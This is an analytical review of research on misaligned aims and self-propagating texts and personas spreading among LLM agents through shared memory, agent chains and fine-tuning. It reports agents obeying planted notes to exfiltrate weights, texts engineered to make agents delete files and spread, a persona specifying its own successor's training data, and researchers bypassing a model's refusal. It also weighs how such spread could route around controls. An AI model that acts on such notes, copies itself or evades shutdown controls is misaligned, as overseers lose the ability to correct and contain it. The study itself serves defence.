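In the forum post *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) raised the broader possibility that the ideas AIs have picked up could predict their behaviour better than their design does. He compared memes in a human mind to the crew of a sailing ship. Knowing who is sailing a ship helps more in predicting where it will go than knowing how large its hold is. An AI like this might have no stable goal, and once deployed it would encounter ideas it had never met in training.

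Another forum member, Daniel Filan, replied that memes need a population to spread in. One powerful AI surrounded by simple programs would have nobody to exchange ideas with, but many AIs that worked alike could develop memes of their own, which people might find hard to predict. Kokotajlo answered that he worried about a scenario in which there are at first few AIs, which mostly carry human ideas and seem aligned, even to themselves. Then companies deploy many more, and because AIs are a different environment from people, different ideas flourish among them.

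In this scenario, an aim could spread without any agent planning it, whereas the most worrying form of Mallen's scenario requires such planning. If this happens, tests on a few agents could miss a problem that appears only in a large population.

Donald Hobson objected that the influence of memes on people is no reason to expect memes to influence AIs. Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility. Later experiments partly address Hobson's objection, because language-model agents do act on ideas from other agents. The experiments do not show that those ideas matter more than training, and some models' strong resistance to such ideas suggests that training often matters more.

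### Selection in deployment against selection in training

The main objection in the discussion of Mallen's essay is that selection on memories affects a model's values less than reinforcement learning does. In reinforcement learning, a developer's software scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Selection on memories only keeps some notes and drops others, while the weights still keep the model close to its trained character. If reinforcement learning did not produce power-seeking values, selection on memories probably won't either.

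The objection assumes only that training and deployment favour similar things. If a model could easily hit on scheming while writing notes, it could probably have easily hit on it in training too. A training record with no scheming is therefore evidence that the model is less likely to scheme later. The commenter also expected faults already seen in training, such as careless work and cheating on tests, to spread through memory before any desire for power did.

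The time selection takes also supports the objection. A company that keeps notes based on how much they help over six months gets only two rounds of selection a year. Judging them daily allows 365 rounds, but favors notes that help that day. A note could survive by looking useful at first and serve some other end later, though the commenter considered this no more natural than an AI gaming its training.

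The reply in the same discussion was that deployment changes what an agent has reason to think about. Almost nothing an agent does in a training exercise matters once the exercise ends, but in deployment its project continues, and later copies can advance or undo its work. An agent with an ambitious task may therefore see a reason, absent in training, to protect its aims. The commenter accepted that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but still doubted that text alone could turn current models into schemers.

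The absence of scheming in training is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what the developer did to achieve it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would readily take up scheming, and that training would expose such a model 80% of the time. If training shows no scheming, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the developer penalised every visible sign of scheming, so that training would expose such a model only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%. The objection is therefore weakest when a developer penalises scheming heavily in training and ignores it afterwards, because the model's good behaviour in training may reflect penalties that no longer apply.

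*OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found some models, during reinforcement learning, writing unauthorised instructions into summaries they would read in later contexts.

The assumption that both processes favour similar things is more doubtful for shared memory. Training rewards success on tasks, while a note can persist because the software loads it automatically or because nobody deletes it. Longevity also matters more than it did for Dawkins's memes, because a single long-lived note can reach every agent without being copied if every session loads the memory. Harm could then spread without several rounds of selection if one agent writes a misaligned note and later agents obey it.

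### One agent writes, another acts

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested that last possibility with 11 models and 20 scenarios. In each scenario, a system prompt gave the first agent a misaligned aim. The agent could save notes to memory but lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on the aim. A second agent then received the memory, an ordinary system prompt and an unrelated task, in a setting where the harmful action was possible. A run counted as a success only if the first agent saved the aim and the second carried it out.

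The researchers used two kinds of prompt for the first agent. One stated the goal outright. The other described only what the agent cared about, for example that its users depended on its continued operation, and did not mention a harmful goal or tell the agent to save anything. The table covers the ten models the researchers could test fully. "Harmful" aims included copying the model's weights to an outside computer, and "undesirable" aims included softening an email the user had dictated word for word.

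| Runs in which the second agent acted on the first agent's aim | Goal stated | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58% | 18% |
| Harmful aims | 48% | 14% |
| Undesirable aims | 68% | 22% |
| Lowest model | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 4% (Mistral Medium) |
| Highest model | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The second agent never took the harmful action when the first had an ordinary prompt, so the misaligned prompt was the source of the behaviour. The researchers searched for prompts that worked for each model and scenario, so the percentages show what can happen but don't estimate how often it would. They also supplied the initial misalignment, so the study tests how a misaligned aim could spread but not whether one would arise on its own.

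Models that resisted writing such notes sometimes still followed them. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on a note written by another copy of itself in one of eight runs, but on a note written by the weaker GPT-5 Mini in five of eight. So if a company replaces a misaligned model with a better one, the new model could still act on the old one's notes.

Das and colleagues also put up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents, in ten combinations of model and scenario. In eight of these, the sessions added a lot to the memory. The note kept nearly its full effect in five of the eight and lost it in the three with the most harmful aims. In one of those three, an agent saved a warning in the eleventh session that the note was malicious, and later agents stopped obeying it. Shared memory can therefore spread a correction as well as a bad aim. The agents could add notes but not delete them,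 which made the original note more durable than it might be in other systems.

Removing the memory tool didn't stop the spread completely, because agents saved their aims in ordinary files. In the combinations the researchers compared, the success rate fell from 71% to 11%, mainly because the second agent often did not find and open the file. Text that loads automatically had a similar advantage in the agent chains.

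The second agents' timing suggests they were following instructions more than adopting values. They attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs where it was possible, but also in 32% of runs where the opportunity was missing or the action made no sense. An agent that understood and shared the aim should have been more selective, although a clumsy one might not be. Even when the first agent started with only values, it turned them into a specific goal before saving them. The second agent inherited that goal, and nobody tested whether it would pursue the underlying values in other ways.

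### Preferences that spill over

Ordinary notes can have broader effects than their writers intended. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of users' preferences, such as impatience or a wish to save money, then set tasks where those preferences should not have applied. The tasks covered 105 scenarios from seven professional fields. In all eight models, the memories led agents to choose worse tool settings, at rates between 38% and 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

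This resembles a value in one important way, since a preference from one setting influenced choices in others. It supports Kokotajlo's view that what an AI has picked up can broadly affect its behaviour. But the researchers supplied the preferences, and the experiment measured how they affected agents' actions, not whether agents came to hold them or passed them on.

### Conventions in a population

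Populations can also settle on habits that nobody planned. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) reports an experiment in which 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, the software paired agents at random and asked both to pick a letter from the same set of ten. They gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five games, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

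With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by about round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed.

Some letters won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference. When agents running Llama 3.1 had to choose between two letters, they chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The first two figures did not differ significantly from an even split. The bias appeared once agents had a history to interpret, because they treated equivalent histories differently depending on which letter had come first. Later games reinforced the bias until M usually won.

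This is the clearest experimental evidence that tests of single agents can fail to predict how a population will behave. An auditor who questioned each agent before its first game would have found no preference for M.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a rival letter. To overturn an established convention, these agents had to make up between 2% of the population (one agent in 48) and 67% (16 in 24), depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a weak convention without any such agents. The popularity of a convention alone therefore does not show how stable it is.

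The agents were choosing arbitrary letters for points, so the experiment shows a lasting convention but not a new value. An agent that switches to M because others use M still has the same goal, which is to match its partner.

### Drift, beliefs and plans

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) examines something closer to moral behaviour. Its agents repeatedly played three-player games in which they could gain by acting selfishly at the group's expense. Agents with default settings became more antisocial over time, and repeating their system prompt often made this worse. Reinforcing the model's existing traits worked better. However, the games rewarded exploitation, so the agents may have learned a better strategy without coming to care less about others. Moving them to a new game that rewarded cooperation would help distinguish these explanations.

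Other work examines beliefs. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) exposes an agent to a group that agrees on something false, then questions the agent either immediately or later, when it is alone and has stored and retrieved a memory of the discussion. This distinguishes conformity from a lasting false memory. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) adds a shared, searchable web where agents publish articles, so a false belief can return to an agent through its own memory or through other agents' articles.

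In July 2026, OpenAI's agents built a message board through which beliefs and goals passed between agents, outside any planned experiment. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes this as cultural transmission in Dawkins's sense. An early agent shared its findings along with a mistaken account of how the test was scored, and later agents accepted the mistake. Agents also came to describe their missions in different ways. But they had all started with tests to pass, so new plans for passing them could explain much of this without any change in values.

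### A test for lasting change

None of these experiments shows a lasting change of values. Das and colleagues show that behaviour influenced by a note can last, Dabas and colleagues show that preferences can affect unrelated tasks, and Ashery and colleagues show that a population can keep a habit that arose within it. A test for such a change would have to combine these features.

Researchers could let one agent with an unusual but harmless aim, such as preserving old file formats, share a memory with many ordinary agents. After several weeks of varied work, they would delete the first agent's notes but keep what the others had written. They would then give the ordinary agents new tasks in which pursuing the aim was relevant but had a drawback, such as taking time from the main job. If these agents still pursued the aim in ways that no note described, and did so more often than a control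 group that had never shared the memory, then sharing the memory would have changed something close to their values.

Wiping the remaining notes should then restore the original behaviour, because the model's weights would not have changed. This would fail if the developer had already trained the model on the notes.

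## Could spreading text come to act as if it had a goal?

An agent can help a text spread without coming to value anything in it. A text can also spread as though it were trying to, although it cannot try to do anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed handling such cases with the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. People can predict a chess program's moves well this way, whether or not the program wants to win. Similarly, a text pattern has an as-if goal if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it aims to spread itself.

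Assuming that a text is trying to spread is useful only if it predicts more than a simpler rule does. An ordinary chain letter doesn't need this assumption, because we can fully explain its spread by the rule that some people follow written requests to copy a letter. But suppose post offices stopped delivering chain letters, and the same letter soon turned up on noticeboards and inside library books. Someone who had assumed that the letter was trying to spread would have expected this, unlike someone using the simpler rule.

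### Selected, planned and persona-driven spread

Three different processes could give a pattern an as-if goal.

Selection can make text look designed to spread even if nobody has that goal, because versions that happen to have useful features leave more copies. Dennett called the reason for such a feature a free-floating rationale, because it explains why the feature exists even though nobody had it in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and gets all the food, but it doesn't need to understand the benefit. Similarly, a text could come to include a line that reassures wary agents.

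In planned spread, the host has the goal because its context contains an instruction to pass the text on. The host treats the instruction as a task and works out how to do it. It may lose the goal when the text leaves its context.

In persona-driven spread, the character that the model presents seeks its own continuation and copies text to achieve this. What counts as continuation depends on what the AI takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible boundaries of the self. *Persona self replication experiment*, a post from the same project, links them to the drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted for almost any agent with goals, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources.

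| What the AI takes itself to be | What it might do to continue | How it might copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | Keep the user talking | Unclear |
| The model's weights | Prevent the model's retirement | Copy the weights out of the developer's control |
| The whole agent, including its software and tools | Get more tools or a smarter model | Start copies on other computers |
| The persona | Get into the training data of future models | Spread through users, as the spiral personas did |

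According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Douglas and colleagues showed that framing a model's identity differently can change its behaviour and self-reports. A prompt can therefore influence which of these drives appears. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* also argues that two systems could share the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. A persona that thought of its copies as separate beings would have less reason to make them.

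### A test that separates them

Researchers could tell these processes apart by changing the hosts' situation and observing what happens to the copying.

| What researchers change | Selected spread | Planned spread | Persona-driven spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route but leave another open | Recovers only if some copies happen to suit the new route | Some hosts switch routes at once | Some hosts switch routes at once |
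| Remove the instruction to spread but keep the persona | Slows if the instruction was what helped it spread | Stops | Continues |
| Promise to keep the persona running if it stops copying | No change | Little change | Copying falls |

A single pattern could show a mixture of these results. Selection might favour a text precisely because it gets hosts to plan, for instance.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the second test. They observed that the texts they generated kept spreading between agents only if the texts contained clear instructions to spread. This counts somewhat against persona-driven spread for those texts, although the researchers did not report removing the instruction from a text that was already spreading. The result doesn't rule out selected spread, since the instruction could be the feature that selection preserved.

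Individual conversations in the chains look more like planned spread. In one, a host carrying the cryptocurrency advertisement told a new agent that it kept finding a strange file and asked whether the agent wanted to see the full text. When the agent agreed, the host sent the text and mentioned that it had noticed the text's pressure tactics. The new agent found this honesty appealing and adopted the text. The host's notes included an instruction to offer newcomers a choice, so part of the approach came from the text, but the host adapted it to the conversation.

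The goal was not very strong, though, because hosts with coding tasks often stopped acting on it. A person who wanted to spread an idea might also get distracted, but would probably remember it later. These hosts often acted on the goal only when the text was in their context and they had nothing else to do.

### The argument from selection

Selection could in principle make text act as if it had a goal, without any planning, just as it produced the cuckoo's behaviour. The argument has five premises, and some are better supported than others.

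| Premise | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Copies vary and inherit some of their differences | Good in the laboratory |
| Some versions spread better because of those differences | Good when researchers choose the survivors, limited otherwise |
| Copying continues for many generations | Up to 20 hops in the laboratory, no clear second hop on Moltbook |
| Improvements build on earlier improvements | Not shown without researchers choosing the survivors |
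| The pattern can reach the same end by different means | Not shown for selection alone |

Text can vary and leave copies as agents exchange messages, while the models' weights stay the same. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* rejected the whole argument, saying that training shapes AI systems and that almost none of them reproduce. This is a fair description of the weights, but the argument is about text.

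The number of generations is a more serious problem. Suppose a new version starts in one host in 1,000, and each of its hosts produces 10% more new hosts per generation than a rival's. It would take about 72 generations to reach half the population. With a 50% advantage, it would take about 17. Ten successive 10% improvements, each reaching half the population before the next appeared, would take over 700 generations, or about two years with daily copying. The pattern would also have to survive that long.

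An agent that reads texts from two lines of descent can combine useful changes from both in one text. Douglas notes that this mixing could speed up adaptation but would also make lineages less coherent. He guesses that it will be fairly difficult in practice, partly because personas seem to benefit from a strong sense of identity, which mixing could weaken.

The ability to switch methods is the hardest part of goal-directed behavior to get from selection alone. A bacterium can sense sugar and swim towards it, but Douglas compares the spreading pattern to a virus because the pattern cannot move or act on its own. A text could list alternative methods, but a longer text gives copying errors more chances to occur. Without such a list, it relies on the host to find a method. Selected features can also be narrow, as many of the texts that evolved in the coding teams did poorly when agents had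 to store them in files between sessions.

### How strong is the evidence from 20 hops?

The best evidence that texts can adapt without a researcher scoring them is still the 20-hop runs by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Altered versions of two of the four action texts spread better than the originals. They left a third text, which changed how software labelled saved code, out of the comparison because it had produced only one slightly different version by the last hop.

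Surviving to the last hop is weak evidence that a version is better, because there were so few hosts. With 20 new agents per hop and a success rate of about one half, each generation had around ten hosts, and each host met about two new agents. A new version that starts in one host and is exactly as good as the others has about a 26% chance of lasting ten more hops. If it converts 60% of new agents instead of 50%, its chance is about 58%. Many survivors could therefore have lasted by luck, and many better versions must have disappeared.

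The separate test on 50 new agents per version is stronger evidence, but only for large improvements. Researchers would need about 385 agents per version to reliably detect an increase from 50% to 60%.

A confirmed improvement would still show only one step of adaptation. One altered text carried a list of the agents that had passed it on, and the list grew with each hop. This change was cumulative, but adding a name is not the same as building a new improvement on an old one. Researchers could look for such improvements by saving every generation and testing whether a second change helps a text spread only when the text already contains the first.

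Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the passage inviting hosts to change the cryptocurrency advertisement might have helped it evolve by producing more variants for selection to act on. The passage might also have survived by chance, copied along with other text that helped the advertisement spread. Testing this would mean running the advertisement with and without the passage for many more hops.

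Agents also chose some of the edits in these runs, whereas genetic mutations arise without regard to their effects. The runs may therefore combine selection with deliberate redesign.

### Redesign by a capable host

If a host can work out how to improve a text, the text can adapt without waiting hundreds of generations for useful random changes. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas lists this among the ways AI personas differ from biological parasites, which cannot strategise. A pattern that leads its hosts to try different approaches and keep what works could adapt faster than selection alone allows. He adds that cults arguably do this already.

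Papadopoulos and colleagues found some support for this while developing their texts. In their main search, a language model read transcripts of earlier attempts, considered what had gone wrong and rewrote the action texts, so even this search involved some redesign. But it failed to find a text that would get Claude Haiku 4.5 to delete files and pass the text on. The researchers then let the coding agent Claude Code run the tests itself, read the results and revise one text at a time, and it found a version that worked.

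This comparison favours redesign, but the second method used Claude Opus 4.6 and the first used Kimi K2.5, so the stronger model may explain the difference. On the simulated social network, neither method found a text that could spread from one agent's post to the next.

The host has to be willing as well as able. Claude refused to help with this work by default. The researchers got around the refusal on Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 was much more cautious. Douglas hopes that smarter AIs will be more aware of attempts to co-opt them and more inclined to resist, though he expects this to develop more slowly than some patterns evolve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted the action texts, which suggests that training can sometimes help resistance catch up within one model generation.

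A host also gets poor feedback. It can see whether a new agent agrees to save a text, but not whether that agent later converts others. A host that redesigns its text could therefore favour versions that persuade new agents but that those agents fail to spread. A host that meets only ten agents can hardly tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, because the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

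The host can partly make up for this by reasoning about its audience. If the new agent runs on the same model, the host can ask itself what it would find persuasive. Selection would still matter, because it tests which redesigned texts keep spreading after their designer has lost contact with them.

### Copying an agent without copying its model

An agent could also spread by starting copies of itself, without persuading any existing agent. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. Anyone can download the rest of the software, and the agent can pay a provider for each use of the model.

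Copying an agent's identity files and notes is much easier than stealing a model. A large model's weights might fill a terabyte, which would take over nine days to upload on a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. A megabyte of identity files and notes would take less than a second. The copy would depend on the model's provider, but the agent would not have to obtain or run the weights itself.

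Selection and planning could work together. An agent can edit its identity files, its copies inherit the edits, and the copies that keep running can make more copies. An agent could also consider which changes would help it operate better and start a copy with those changes. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* expected self-sustaining agents to come under pressure to earn money, run many copies and gain influence over people and other models. The commenter argued that developers could not remove these tendencies just by training the next model differently.

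The cost of running a model is an immediate obstacle. For example, a hypothetical agent that costs $20 a day to run and needs $50 to start a copy could afford one every ten days if it earned $25 a day. At $15 a day, it would shut down when its savings ran out, however well it had planned its spread. In early 2026, only expensive models could make such an agent effective, and many attempts by agents to earn money failed. Fraud could also bring in money, but it would attract attention.

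Agents were also too passive. OpenClaw agents running the strongest models often asked permission before acting, even when their owners wanted them to go ahead. The personal agents OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 do more without being asked, but finding useful work unprompted is still far from setting up an independent copy. An agent would also have to get past the identity checks and bot detection on hosting and payment services.

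When agents that spread text depend on a few model providers, those companies can stop the spread if they can tell the agents from ordinary customers. This protection is weaker than it was in early 2026, when downloadable models were poor at long tasks. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was only about three months behind the best closed ones. An agent running on a downloadable model would still need computers and money, but no model provider could cut it off.

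Many lineages would probably die out anyway. Most changes to an agent's files could make it worse, and an agent that depends on one model may fail when the provider replaces it. Douglas notes that personas face model changes every few months. He thinks this could favour patterns that work on many models, or cause frequent extinctions. A lineage that found a reliable income could still spread quickly, because starting a copy is cheap.

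### A persona that specified its own copy

*Persona self replication experiment* tests whether a persona can direct its own transfer to new weights. The researchers took a popular "awakened" persona from Reddit, whose prompt contains strong claims about identity and phrases meant to restore the character. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o, adjusting its weights through further training on 224 chosen conversations, to make it more receptive to the persona. They then gave the fine-tuned model the persona's prompt and treated the result as the original.

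Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a helper, explained fine-tuning to the persona and asked what a successor should preserve. Sonnet extracted a list of topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid from the answers. It then played users who followed this specification, while the original persona wrote the replies. The researchers used the resulting 50 conversations to fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4o.

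The researchers removed the persona's prompt and had the model rate seven identities from −2 to +2, to test whether the new weights favoured the persona. The preference score is the rating of the awakened identity minus the average rating of the other six.

| Model, without the persona's prompt | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o trained on the researchers' 224 conversations | +0.88 |
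| GPT-4o trained on the 50 conversations the persona specified | +1.38 |
| Untrained Llama 3.3 70B | +0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on the same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

"Untrained" here means without the experiment's fine-tuning. The change in GPT-4o was large, and training had not simply made it rate everything higher, since its average rating of the other identities stayed at about 0.6. The Llama result is much weaker. Each score is an average of four trials, so raising the awakened identity's rating by one point in a single trial would add 0.25, more than the total difference of 0.17. The training replies came from GPT-4o, which may have made the transfer to Llama harder.

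The post concludes that the persona's specification worked better than the researchers' own selection. The scores fit that conclusion, but the two sets of conversations also differed in other ways. For example, the original had already been through fine-tuning when it wrote its replies for the second set. A fairer comparison would have Sonnet write a specification without consulting the persona, then use the same original to produce the replies.

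A high preference score also doesn't prove that a character is coherent. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extended the switching tests from *The Artificial Self* and found that models could consistently prefer an incoherent identity in their system prompt, even when offered coherent ones. The pattern was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but still present. The main scores here come from models that had no such system prompt, so this finding applies to them only indirectly.

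The researchers then tested whether the original could recognise its own replies. It wrote 50 questions. For each one, it compared its own answer with another model's and chose the one more like itself. If it could not tell them apart, it would be right about half the time.

| Model that wrote the other answer | Original chose itself, other model had no persona prompt | Original chose itself, other model had the persona prompt |
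|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 100% | 22% |
| Same weights as the original | 96% | 52% |
| The new copy | 98% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Not reported | 52% |

When the copy had the persona's prompt, the original recognised itself in 29 of 50 trials. If the original had been guessing, a result at least this far from half would happen about 32% of the time (p = 0.32). This doesn't show that the two were identical, because with only 50 trials the original's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 71%.

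Much of the copy's success in passing for the original seems to have come from the prompt. Without it, the original spotted the copy 98% of the time, even though the copy strongly preferred the awakened identity when offered a choice. Fine-tuning had changed the model's stated preferences, but not enough to make it act like the persona by default. GPT-4o with the prompt but no fine-tuning was even more convincing than the copy, and the original took it for the genuine one in 78% of trials.

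That figure also shows a problem with the judge. If the original could not distinguish the two, it should have chosen the untrained model about half the time. It evidently detected a difference but chose the wrong answer as more authentic. The wording of the question also mattered. With an earlier wording, the original chose the fine-tuned Llama over itself in 74% of trials. The researchers changed the wording to discourage it from choosing exaggerated versions, and the Llama figure in the table comes from the new wording. The table doesn't include an untrained Llama with the prompt, so it can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

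The Llama result is some evidence that such personas can transfer to other models, at least if the persona has a detailed prompt. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* held that they cannot. Spiral users often got poor copies when they moved their personas, but they may have relied on pasted conversations or cared about details that these 50 questions didn't cover.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a persona would try to copy itself, because the researchers chose the goal, prepared the original's weights, supplied the training tools and had Sonnet ask what to preserve. They could instead give the persona the same tools and an unrelated task, then see whether it started a copy unprompted. They could run the same test on an ordinary persona as a baseline. They could then offer to preserve the first persona in another way and check whether it still tried to make copies.

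Douglas had expected more capable models to attempt technical forms of spread, such as writing scripts for fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a persona can help design the training data once someone gives it a capable assistant. This makes technical spread more plausible, but whether a persona would seek its own continuation, rather than just follow a request, remains untested.

### Why the source of the goal matters

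Selected and intended spread lead to different predictions about what happens after someone blocks a route. Suppose a pattern has 1,000 hosts and a new control reduces R to 0.6. On average, the hosts would produce about 1,500 more copies before the pattern died out. If spread were only selected, and one copy in 10,000 happened to have a change that got around the control, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of those copies had it. If spread were intended, and one host in 100 could work out a way around the control, about ten of the existing hosts would do so at once.

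Blocking one route at a time may therefore work against text that spreads through selection, but fail when the hosts intend to spread it. A defender facing hosts that can plan, like the agents that made backup copies on the German wiki, would need to close several routes at once or remove the hosts' reason for spreading the text. Removing the instruction should stop planned spread, but spread driven by a persona might continue until the persona was gone.

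The difference also affects what investigators can learn by questioning agents. A host that plans to spread a text may reveal the plan in its answers or notes. If the text spreads through selection instead, there may be no plan to reveal, and investigators would have to compare many versions to see which are becoming more common. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* contrasted an evolutionary view, which looks only at what spreads, with an economic view, in which AIs choose tactics to serve their aims. On the economic view, what an AI sincerely wants is useful evidence about what it will do.

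Some controls work whether selection or a host produced the spreading text. Protecting instruction files makes the text harder to keep, and a provider can end its spread by shutting down every host. Other measures depend on the process. A developer might reduce persona-driven spread by promising to keep a persona available, since the persona would then have less reason to copy itself. But the same promise could backfire under selection if developers preserved the personas that pleaded most convincingly. Patterns that produced such pleas would then last longer and could leave more copies, whether or not the personas were sincere.
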